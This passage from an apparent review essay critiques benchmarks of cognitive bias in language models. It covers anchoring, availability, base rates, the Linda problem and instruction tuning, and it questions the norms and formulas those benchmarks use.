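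This method depends heavily on the labels, and some of the researchers' own examples are doubtful. One offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers call it biased to take the 100 because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But standard decision theory allows people to avoid risk. Someone who has only 60 coins, and who values each doubling of their wealth equally, should take the certain 100. In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. The researchers call it biased to choose the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because each is supposedly equally likely to be the therapist. That is true only before anyone sees the clothes, which are evidence about a person's job.

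Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a broader benchmark in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They mark models for accuracy on logic problems and on bias items, including the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. They also use self-rating questionnaires such as the Need for Cognition scale, on which people rate how much they enjoy thinking. A model's answers to that scale describe the character it presents, which may have little to do with how well it reasons.

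The benchmark's games raise a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Zhou and colleagues count defection as rational in a single game. When the game repeats without end, they reward efficient outcomes, which require cooperation. Game theory can justify both standards, because players in an endless game can punish defection later. But a model that always cooperates will gain on the repeated-game measure and lose on the single-game one, and a combined score would hide this. Counting defection as rational in the single game is also disputable, because all the players are copies of the same model. Copies with the same prompt will usually make the same choice, and some decision theorists argue that a player who knows this should cooperate.

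*CogBias* sorts biases into four families and tests three older models using items from existing collections, including those of Malberg and colleagues. It defines bias as a departure from a correct answer that researchers can compute. For the judgement family, however, it counts the model's answer without the trigger as correct, so a model that gives the same bad answer both times gets full marks. For social items, the correct response to an ambiguous question about people from different groups is that the answer can't be determined. The case for that norm is partly moral, since assigning blame by group would be unfair even if statistics slightly favoured one answer.

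One of its measures has a plain flaw. When models answer opinion questions, the order of the options should not matter, and a model that ignored order would pick the first option 36.8% of the time. The benchmark scores models by this formula:

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

By this formula, a model with no order bias scores 0.74, while one that picks the first option half the time scores a perfect 1. The three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, so they were biased by any sensible measure, but the score could mislead a developer trying to remove the last of the bias.

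The table compares the four benchmarks, including how far each prevents a model from scoring well by recognising a famous item.

| Benchmark | What counts against a model | Main norm | Protection against recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | Changing its answer when the trigger appears | Consistency | New scenarios, generated by GPT-4o from published test designs |
| Knipper and colleagues | Choosing the answer labelled as biased | Differs by item | New scenarios with varied details |
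| Zhou and colleagues | Low marks on puzzles, questionnaires and games | Logic, self-description and game theory | Weak, since many items come from established tests |
| *CogBias* | Changing its answer, following the order of options or guessing from stereotypes | Consistency and fairness | Paired versions, but from public collections |

New scenarios reduce the risk that a model will recognise the test, but don't remove it. A model trained on text about anchoring may still recognise the test from an odd percentage in a question about a budget, even if the details about the company are new. Peruchini and Teixeira measure the effect of recognition directly by giving the famous item and a new one side by side.

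### Items with an agreed norm

Some items in these collections have answers that both sides of the rationality debate would accept. Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% death rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so a patient who wants to survive should choose that surgeon. For other items, the answer marked correct depends on an assumption that reasonable people may reject.

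| Item | Norm | Would defenders accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two surgeons, differently described | Choose the better survival rate | Yes |
| Same options in a different order | Make the same choice | Yes |
| Equal-prize bets on "teller" and "feminist teller" | Choose the bet more likely to win | Yes |
| Checking drinkers' ages | Look for possible rule-breakers | Yes |
| Linda, with no stakes | Rank by probability alone | Often not |
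| Wason cards with an arbitrary rule | Look only for counterexamples | Often not |
| A certain 100 coins or a gamble | Maximise the average number of coins | No |
| Guessing a job from clothes | Ignore the clothes | No |

Whether an answer counts as an error can depend on the wording of the question. The main defences of the usual answer to the Linda question no longer apply if the wording includes "whether or not she is a feminist" and participants are told that their answer will be used as a probability and are offered a prize. If participants in the Wason task are told that the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, turning the two cards named in the rule is a mistake. A benchmark could include both the original and the clarified versions. Failing only the original may reflect a reasonable but unintended reading of the question, while failing both probably reflects an error.

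Combining both kinds of item in one score can change which model looks better. Knipper and colleagues found that Microsoft's phi-4 resisted bias 73.6% of the time on average and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview 71.4%. Even if nearly half the items in that average were sound, the ranking would still depend on the rest. Leaving out the category that includes the gamble over coins shrinks phi-4's lead from 2.1 points to 1.0. QwQ led on framing, the category that includes the two surgeons, by 84.5% to 82.2%.

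A disputed norm can also affect attempts to remove a bias. *CogBias* tested steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. The pattern for judgement biases came from comparing the model's activity when it was told that earlier examples of similar situations often indicate how things will turn out with its activity when it was told that they do not reliably do so. The second instruction is poor general advice, since past cases are often the best evidence available. Steering cut the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%, but steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its scores on general ability tests by up to 19 percentage points. Llama's scores barely fell, so the strength of the steering in Qwen, rather than the norm, may have caused the drop.

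A benchmark should report results for each type of item, rather than one total, and name the norm it used. *CogBias* partly does this by separating its four families and warning that the sizes of their biases are not comparable. For disputed items, the most useful figure is how often the model chose each answer, without calling either one an error. For items with a known correct answer, the benchmark should report accuracy alongside consistency, because a model can be consistently wrong. It should also report the difference in results between famous items and new ones with the same structure, which was 56 points for ChatGPT on the Linda problem.

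People who use models for different purposes could then interpret the same results differently. A clinic that wants diagnostic probabilities needs a model that never rates "flu and pneumonia" as more likely than "flu". A psychologist who uses GPT-5 as a simulated participant may want one that chooses the feminist bank teller as often as people do.

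## Anchoring and availability

The benchmark item that mentions 87% before asking how much of a budget to spend copies a famous experiment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether African countries made up more or less of the United Nations than the percentage on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the true percentage. Their median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Psychologists call this pull towards a number one has just considered anchoring, and the number is the anchor. They often measure it with an index:

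anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel it is 20/55, or 36%. Someone who ignored the wheel would have an index of zero.

Some anchors are sensible starting points. When Americans try to work out what year George Washington was first elected president, many start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. They then move forward, because the war had to end and the country needed a constitution. A typical answer is about 1786.5, which covers about 80% of the distance from 1776 to the correct year, 1789.

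Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as this kind of process, in which people start from a number, adjust it, and stop too soon. If so, the people influenced by the wheel made two mistakes, because they started from a bad number and adjusted it too little. Someone who answers 1786 made only the second, and stopping early may not be a mistake.

### How long to keep adjusting

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested a model in which people stop adjusting at the best moment, given what their time is worth. A person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the change makes the estimate more plausible in light of what they know, they accept it. If it makes the estimate less plausible, they accept it only some of the time. After enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on the anchor. But each step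 takes time, so the person chooses the number of steps that minimises the total cost:

total cost = expected error + cost per step × number of steps

Suppose the anchor is 10 units from the truth and each step removes 20% of the remaining error. The first step removes 2 units and the second 1.6, but the eleventh removes only 0.21 and the twelfth 0.17. If a step must remove at least 0.2 units of error to justify the effort, the twelfth isn't worth taking.

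| Cost per step | Best number of steps | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 3.06 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 1.68 | 3.2 | 4.88 |

In this simplified version, the remaining error always lies on the anchor's side of the truth, so someone who makes the best use of their time will still look biased. People don't know how far off an anchor is, so they have to choose the number of steps in advance. After eleven steps, the error is 0.86 if the anchor was 10 units from the truth and 3.9 if it was 45 units away. The model therefore predicts an error proportional to the anchor's distance from the truth.

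This justifies stopping early, but not starting from a number on a wheel. In ordinary conversation, starting from a number in a question can make sense because people who ask "Is it more or less than 65?" usually have a reason to think 65 is plausible, but subjects who have just watched the wheel spin can't assume that. Starting from any number already in mind does save the effort of finding a better one. In the example, though, an anchor 45 units away needs about seven more steps than one 10 units away to reach the same accuracy, so using the farther anchor would be rational only if finding the closer one took more effort than those seven steps.

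### Predicting buses for points

Lieder and colleagues tested the model by setting the penalties for time and error. People saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would leave. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. Depending on the round, people lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, supplied no anchor. In the second, with 43, people first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time.

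| Cost of time | Cost of error | Adjustment, no anchor supplied | Adjustment, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

(Adjustment is the share of the distance from the estimated starting point to the true departure time that people's predictions covered.)

As the model predicts, people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for taking time was high. However, the percentages exaggerate how far they fell short. The researchers drew each departure time at random, so nobody could have known exactly how late the bus would be on a given day. The best prediction is near the average delay, which is too high when the bus is only slightly late and too low when it is very late. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore seem to have adjusted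 by less than 100%. The differences between the rows are better evidence, since the same kind of randomness affected every row.

The second experiment also fits the model less neatly than the table suggests. The supplied times were three minutes after the first bus was due and three minutes after the second, or 3 and 23 minutes in the researchers' example, where the buses ran 20 minutes apart. The average prediction was 10.0 minutes with the low anchor and 12.1 with the high one, an anchoring index of only about 10%. The starting points that the researchers inferred from the predictions were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, far from 3 and 23. Most people apparently didn't start from the supplied time, or not from that alone. *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad's paper, reports that for two decades, studies that tracked people's reasoning found no sign of step-by-step adjustment in the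 wheel experiment and others like it. The evidence for such adjustment comes mainly from questions like the one about Washington, where people supply their own starting point.

A more general objection is that a model of this kind can excuse any error if its defender is free to choose the costs. Someone who stops after three steps in the example above is still 5.12 units from the truth. That is a large error, but it is optimal if a step costs between 1.02 and 1.28 units. When the same team fitted the model to ten earlier findings about anchoring, the estimated number of steps ranged from 5 to 1,000. (Part of the reason is that many small steps have the same effect as a few large ones.)

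The bus experiments partly meet this objection because the researchers fixed the costs beforehand. But the results confirmed only the direction of the effect, which would be the same for anyone who tries harder when money is at stake. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people make fine adjustments to their effort or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one. A harder test would be to measure how much accuracy each extra second adds, and then predict when people will stop.

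Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts this kind of analysis as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to reason. That position seems right for now. The model gives a plausible reason why people stop early, but to call their answers rational, we would need to know that thinking longer would have taken real time or effort, and that saving it was worth more than the accuracy they gave up.

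### Wrong code in the prompt

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), Jones and Steinhardt tested two early code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, for anchoring. They gave the models 164 short programming problems, each preceded by a wrong solution to the same problem. The wrong solution had the right function name and up to eight correct opening lines, followed by an error such as printing the inputs instead of returning an answer.

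Both models solved fewer problems when the prompt included the wrong solution, and they often copied parts of it. When the prompt contained at least one correct line, Codex copied the loop from the wrong solution in 32% to 61% of its programs and the print command in 26% to 44%. With a second type of wrong ending, it used the faulty return line in 26% to 46% of its programs but copied the whole wrong solution in only 7% to 12%, so it wasn't just repeating the prompt. Jones and Steinhardt compared this to the way people adjust too little from an initial value.

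In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad raises three objections:

- Jones and Steinhardt did not show that the models start from the wrong solution and adjust it.
- The wrong solutions were relevant, since they resembled correct ones and even contained parts of them.
- The models had learned from mostly honest code, so they had good reason to trust what was in the prompt.

The first objection is correct, but it only counts against a claim about how the models work. A model could misuse an anchor without adjusting anything.

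The second is more important, because using a relevant anchor is learning from evidence. Thorstad's example is the listing price of a house, which affects what people will pay for it. Suppose a buyer's own valuation is $300,000, with a standard error of $40,000, and the house is on the market for $360,000. If listing prices have a standard error of $30,000, independent of the buyer's error, the best estimate gives the listing price a weight of 64% and comes to about $338,000. The buyer's anchoring index is then 64%, well above the figure for the wheel, even though the buyer has made no mistake.

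Showing that Codex is biased therefore requires showing that it gave the wrong code too much weight. Every anchor in the experiment was wrong by design, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove this. But the prompts do provide some evidence of overuse. Each problem came with examples of inputs and correct outputs, and a careful programmer would have noticed that a function that prints its inputs and returns nothing fails them. A fairer experiment would mix right and wrong earlier solutions in the proportions found in real projects, and check whether the model relies on them more than their accuracy justifies.

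Another experiment in the same paper makes the third objection harder to apply. Jones and Steinhardt started the prompt with an unrelated function whose only line marks it as not yet written. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and it copied that line into 92% of its answers. Codex's makers trained it to predict code from public projects, and when one function in a file is unfinished, the next often is too. The copied line may therefore have been quite a good prediction, but it was worthless to a programmer who wanted the function written.

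Thorstad is probably right that these models were responding sensibly to what their training had taught them about prompts, but their errors can still do harm. Jones and Steinhardt used the same approach to find prompts that led Codex to delete files by mistake, and a mistaken deletion does the same damage whether or not the error was rational. Trusting the prompt is also less reasonable for a model that reads web pages and other people's code, some of which may be there to mislead it.

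Even well-placed trust in an earlier judgement can do harm when judgements need to be independent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that when models grade the work of other models, earlier scores compromise the independence of their grades. Suppose two graders make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If the second sees the first grade and reports the average of that grade and its own, the variance of its error falls to 0.5, which makes it a better grader. But if a developer then averages the two reported grades, the first grader's opinion counts three times as much as the second's, and the variance of the average is 0.625. It would have been 0.5 if the second grader had never seen the first grade. The simplest remedy is to hide the earlier score, which requires no retraining.

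### Random numbers and reliable sources

A good test of anchoring in a model must distinguish misuse of a number from sensible use. Jhang (2026) built such a test for recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Each question has a factual answer, and the anchor is that answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, so if the true figure is 600, the model is shown 900 or 400. One version of the test attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculates an anchoring index for each version, using logarithms so that the two anchors are equally far from the truth.

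The difference between the two indices is the informative figure. Suppose a model answers 660 and 600 after the two random numbers, and 800 and 450 after the two numbers from the reliable source. Its index is 12% for the random numbers and 71% for the reliable source. The 12% is a bias by any definition, while the 71% is not obviously one, though a model that already knows the answer should ignore the reliable source too.

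Earlier studies of anchoring in models have produced conflicting results. Jhang summarizes a test of 11 models in which larger models and those trained to reason were less susceptible. Lou and Sun (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Differences in confidence may explain some of the conflict. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confidently wrong could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

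We would expect part of that pattern from a good reasoner. If the house buyer's own valuation had a standard error of $60,000 instead of $40,000, the listing price should get a weight of 80% instead of 64%. Uncertainty justifies relying more on relevant information but not on a random number, so relevant and random anchors need separate scores here too.

Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests covering five kinds of bias. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as worth attention. That effect concerned judgements made after learning an outcome, not anchoring. People can improve their estimates by averaging several guesses, but similar remedies may make models less accurate. When Jhang asked models for several estimates with a weight for each, the request for weights increased their average error on problems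 with a known Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points.

A debiasing objective that penalised every movement towards a number in the prompt would teach a model to ignore even informative numbers, such as listing prices. A better objective would reward accurate final estimates on prompts that include numbers from sources of varying reliability and describe those sources honestly. A model could then earn a high reward only by giving no weight to numbers from a random generator and a lot of weight to numbers from reliable sources.

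### Whether order effects are inevitable

Some researchers think no training could remove anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) presents three theorems about models that read from left to right: they must favour early information, they must be influenced by anchors, and these biases can't feasibly be corrected exactly. The argument begins with attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the text so far. A token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but never to later ones, so the first token is available to every step that follows.

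Wu and colleagues infer that an earlier position always receives more total attention than a later one. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, which require only that attention is never negative, that no token attends to later ones, and that attention is above zero somewhere. In a text of three tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself. The second might give 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third might give 10% to the first, 80% to the second and 10% to itself. The totals are then 1.2, 1.7 and 0.1, so the second token receives more attention than the first even though every assumption holds. The proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions it compares.

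The first theorem, on favouring early information, is that for some inputs, rearranging the tokens changes the model's output. One of its assumptions, that the output depends on position as well as content, is nearly the same claim. Sensitivity to order is not a fault in itself, since a model needs it to distinguish "Ann owes Bill" from "Bill owes Ann". It would be a bias if the answer changed when the order shouldn't matter, as with a list of job candidates. The theorem doesn't show that this must happen, or that the first candidate would benefit.

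According to the second theorem, an anchor must leave some trace in the answer because the model attends to it somewhat. But a later stage of processing can discard what an earlier one took in, much as a person can read a number and disregard it. Wu and colleagues roughly estimate the trace at 3.2 nats or more for a typical model (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). That is impossible in the usual experiment, where the anchor is either high or low, so an answer can reveal at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, about it.

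The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove the effect of order. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of n items takes n! runs, which is 120 for five items and over 3.6 million for ten. Other methods can take far fewer. A developer could sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them, so that a single run would give the same answer whatever the original order, though items early in the alphabet might still have an advantage. If each item can be scored separately, the model can also read them one at a time. By the paper's formula, averaging over 2,500 random orders is enough to reduce the typical error to one percentage point in the worst case.

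The experiments are more useful than the theorems. Across 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, anchors tended to have more influence the earlier they appeared in an eight-sentence text. In a study of 289 people, estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came before some background information, and 68% when it came after. People who read the background first could form their own estimate before seeing the anchor, which would explain the difference without any theory of attention. The six models with published figures had anchoring rates between 38% and 51%. All six read from left to right, so the differences must come from something else, such as their training, which developers can change.

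### A classifier that was supposed to guess 20%

Availability is another mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in the 1970s. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, subjects heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. The famous names were easier to recall, and subjects judged that the list had contained more women.

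Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind is often reasonable, since common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes the examples memorable. A model that has learned how often each answer occurs in its training data does not make this error, because it relies on the frequencies themselves. Yet researchers have treated this reliance as availability bias and tried to remove it.

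Thorstad discusses a 2023 study in which Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of drug pairs. Four of the five labels were for different kinds of statement about an interaction, and the fifth, "negative", meant that the text described no interaction. In the data, 85.2% of cases were negative. Lin and Ng then replaced all the medical terms in the descriptions with "N/A". They argued that a model with no information about the drugs should give each label a probability of 20%, and they counted any departure from that as bias.

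| Training examples | Bias score for "negative" | Share of cases labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

(The last column adds back the 20% that the score subtracts.)

Apart from the erratic result at 100 examples, the supposed bias grew as the model saw more data. To a Bayesian, this looks like learning, because someone who knows only that 85.2% of cases are negative should have a credence of 85.2% that a given case is negative. Thorstad points out that, by this standard, even the fully trained model relied on the base rate too little.

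A credence of 85.2% in "negative" also does better than 20% on the Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.126 rather than 0.551 on cases drawn from this data set. The 20% would be unjustified even if the altered sentences weren't really empty. Lin and Ng could argue that they weren't, since "avoid taking N/A with N/A" still sounds like advice about an interaction, but a calibrated model's credences must average 85.2% over all the sentences, however much the remaining words reveal about each one.

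The uniform guess also depends on how the labels are divided. With four labels for kinds of interaction and one, "negative", for no described interaction, the "unbiased" credence that a pair of drugs has no described interaction is 20%. Merging the four kinds of interaction into one label raises it to 50%, and splitting "negative" into two labels instead raises it to 33%, although the evidence hasn't changed. The base rate is 85.2% under all three schemes.

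This would matter little if the correction affected only sentences full of "N/A". But a model trained to start from 20% may carry that starting point over to real sentences. Suppose the wording of a description is three times as likely if there is an interaction as if there is none:

| Starting credence in "no interaction" | Credence after reading the description |
|---|---|
| 85.2% (base rate) | 66% |
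| 50% (uniform over two labels) | 25% |
| 20% (uniform over five labels) | 8% |

The first row is correct for the original data. Training meant to make a model less biased would give it the debiased starting point, leaving it 92% confident of an interaction in cases where the true figure is 34%.

### When the training base rate should not count

The Bayesian objection assumes that the model will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Often it won't. Imagine a hospital where pharmacists pass on only the descriptions they find suspicious, and half of these turn out to describe an interaction. The 85.2% is then the wrong base rate, and a model that sticks to it will miss interactions. If the descriptions within each class are otherwise similar, a developer can correct the model's answers without retraining it:

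new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

In the example, the old odds of "no interaction" are 66 to 34, or about 1.92. The base-rate odds were 5.76 in training and are 1 in the hospital, so the new odds are 1.92 / 5.76, or about 0.33, which is a credence of 25%. This matches the middle row of the table only because half of the hospital's cases are negative. If 70% were negative, the uniform guess would be wrong again, but the formula would still work.

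A model should also give no weight to training frequencies that the developer chose. Developers sometimes train on equal numbers of common and rare cases so that the model has enough rare ones to learn from, and the resulting 50% doesn't reflect how common those cases are among patients. In other systems, a later stage adds the base rate, for example from a pharmacy's records. The classifier's output should then reflect only how strongly the text indicates an interaction. If it already included the base rate, the system would count that rate twice, just as the developer with two graders counted the first grade more than once.

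A hospital might also want a more cautious model because missing an interaction is much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason to change how the hospital acts on the model's probabilities, but not to change the probabilities themselves. If a missed interaction is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should check every case where the probability of an interaction is above 1/21, or about 5%. With the original base rate, a sentence that gives no evidence either way has a 14.8% chance of describing an interaction, so a pharmacist would check it even if the model were no more cautious.

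## Why language models repeat human errors

The drug classifier leans towards "negative" because of the frequencies in its training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human errors in much the same way. If so, a model giving the same answer as people is poor evidence that the answer is reasonable.

In 2023, Dorst tested GPT-4 on four tasks that people reliably get wrong. In one, it had to pick the larger city in each of 34 American pairs. Its average confidence was 73.3%, but 52.9% of its answers were right. Dorst had chosen cities close in population rank, so even a perfect reasoner might have shown some of this gap. GPT-4 identified the original Linda problem, but when Dorst changed the details slightly, it rated the conjunction as more likely than one of its parts.

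He also asked GPT-4 for five sequences of 100 fair coin tosses. Real tosses switch between heads and tails about half the time. GPT-4's sequences switched 60.8% of the time, about as often as sequences people make up. They contained only nine runs of four or more heads or tails in a row, where a real coin would produce about 30, and none of the nine was longer than four.

In the last task, a bag of marbles was either two-thirds red or two-thirds green. GPT-4 saw ten red draws and ten green ones. Each marble was put back after it was drawn, so the order didn't matter, and the probability GPT-4 gave to "mostly red" should have ended at 50%. It ended at 61.5% when the early draws were mostly red and at 35% when they were mostly green.

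Dorst's cautious conclusion is that such errors don't show that a system handles uncertainty without using probabilities, since GPT-4 makes them even though it works by computing probabilities. The radical conclusion is that the errors may be signs of rationality, as defenders of resource rationality have argued about people.

The cautious conclusion is correct, but GPT-4's probabilities are about words. If 85% of people choose "feminist bank teller", a perfect predictor of human answers will give that answer a probability of 85%. That is a calibrated forecast of what people write, not an estimate of how likely Linda is to be a feminist bank teller. A system can therefore predict text very well and still write incoherent things about Linda. Likewise, a person's brain could process vision in a Bayesian way even if the person reasons badly about Linda.

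### The objection that GPT-4 copies people

Several readers objected to Dorst that GPT-4 repeats these errors because it predicts human text, which contains them. One reader proposed a better test of the model's own biases. If "cats are sleek" appears twice as often in the training text as "cats are fluffy", the model should predict "sleek" twice as often as "fluffy". A different ratio would be an error that the model itself had added.

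Dorst replied that if GPT-4 only copied people, it should be about as smart as the average internet user, yet it did very well on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its training text presumably included right and wrong answers to both LSAT questions and the Linda problem. Anyone who thinks it was copying has to explain why it learned the right answers to LSAT questions but the wrong answer to the Linda problem.

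One plausible explanation, suggested by another reader, is that a model predicts what the likely writer in a given context would say, rather than what the average person would say. Answers to LSAT questions appear mostly in study guides, which are usually right. Sketches of people like Linda appear in stories and conversation, where people go by the impression a character makes. GPT-4's answers fit this account well. It gave the textbook answer to the original Linda problem, which appears mainly in texts that explain the fallacy, and the popular answer to a reworded version.

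Dorst also wanted to know whether later models would make the same errors. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 50 conjunction items. The models broke the rule on 0% to 10% of them. This counts against the radical conclusion, since an error that is a sign of good reasoning should persist in better reasoners. The result isn't decisive, because developers may have trained their models to avoid a famous fallacy. The instructions also asked for probability estimates, which leaves less room for the defence that the model was offering an informative guess.

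### When agreement between systems is evidence

People and models both tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's mistaken inferences, or that people and models may have developed the same habit separately because it works. People mostly reason about familiar situations, where their beliefs are a good guide, and models mostly predict text whose claims are believable.

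If humans and language models arrived at the same habit separately, their agreement supports the view that the habit is rational, because different systems are more likely to settle on the same habit if it is a good one. The more independent they were, the stronger this support is. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a habit is a good solution, and that a system working alone has an 80% chance of adopting it if it is good and a 20% chance if it isn't.

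| What we learn | Credence that the habit is a good solution |
|---|---|
| People have the habit | 80% |
| A model has it too, and certainly copied it | 80% |
| A model has it too, with an even chance that it copied it | 86% |
| A model has it too, and certainly arrived at it separately | 94% |

Thorstad may be right, in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, that a defence of a human reasoning pattern also applies to a model that shows the same pattern. But finding the pattern in a model strengthens the defence only if the model didn't simply copy it from humans. Even if humans and models developed the pattern separately, it may work well only in the situations they usually meet.

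There is some evidence that models don't simply copy human errors. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so the models couldn't have copied the answers, though they could have copied a habit. The models were also less confident on logic problems that people took longer to answer, even though ordinary text rarely records how long people take. But people may write less consistent answers to those problems, and a model could pick that up. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues found that larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were more logical than both smaller versions and people. If models only copied the typical person, the larger versions, which predict text better, should have made more of the typical person's mistakes.

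But people and models don't match perfectly, which weakens the case that they converged. They made different errors on the Wason selection task, where Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report that people did much worse than large models.

### What instruction tuning brings out

Post-training is another possible source of these errors. Its first step is usually instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Their bias score is the change in how often a model picks a given answer when the feature meant to trigger the bias is present. A score of 1 is the largest possible shift in the direction of the human bias.

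| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

(Each cell shows the score before and after. The later GPT-3 model had also learned from human feedback.)

The certainty test uses a better standard for bias than the benchmark item that counted taking a certain 100 coins as biased. It first offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. It then multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. People often prefer the $4,000 gamble in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second. In standard decision theory, dislike of risk can justify choosing the $3,000 option both times, but not switching.

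The researchers also tested the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to buy the product it resembles. The results were mixed, and the decoy made some tuned models less likely to choose the similar product.

A bias score near zero before tuning doesn't show that a model was rational, because a model that picks answers at random or calls every argument valid also scores zero. The untuned models often failed to answer at all, so Itzhak and colleagues had to compare the probabilities the models assigned to a list of possible answers. Instruction tuning may have taught the models to respond to the details of a question, which would reveal a bias they already had.

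Other evidence supports this reading. Chinchilla showed strong belief bias without instruction tuning, and Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference between tuned and untuned models. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* gives preliminary evidence of another bias in models without fine-tuning or human feedback. These models favoured options that had given high rewards relative to the alternatives, sometimes over options with higher absolute rewards.

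### Swapping the training examples

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by training two models, OLMo and T5, on both their own and each other's instruction data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Scores were more alike among models that shared the same pretraining than among models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining.

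The clearest case was belief bias on valid arguments. Both models scored close to zero before tuning. With their original instruction data, T5 rose to 0.50 and OLMo fell to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the data, most versions of each model still moved in its original direction. Something in the pretrained models therefore affected how they responded to later training, although the test couldn't detect it before tuning.

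The grouping was weak, however. On a measure of how cleanly the models separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. Chance also affected the models' scores. The average scores from three training runs had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original tuned models, so a developer who tests a single run could easily credit a new dataset with a change caused by the random seed.

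"Pretraining" here covers everything that differed between the starting models, including their size and design, so the experiment doesn't show that the biases came from human errors in the text. A direct test would pretrain the same model on different texts, which the researchers considered too expensive. Their main experiment also used example answers rather than human ratings, so it doesn't rule out an effect from preference training.

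### Opposite shifts in different model families

*OptimismBench* compares models before and after the whole of post-training. In each of 60 scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They then calculated:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic.

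But the formula doesn't measure optimism. It is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so it treats success and failure exactly alike:

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | +20 |
| 40% | 80% | +20 |
| 70% | 15% | −15 |

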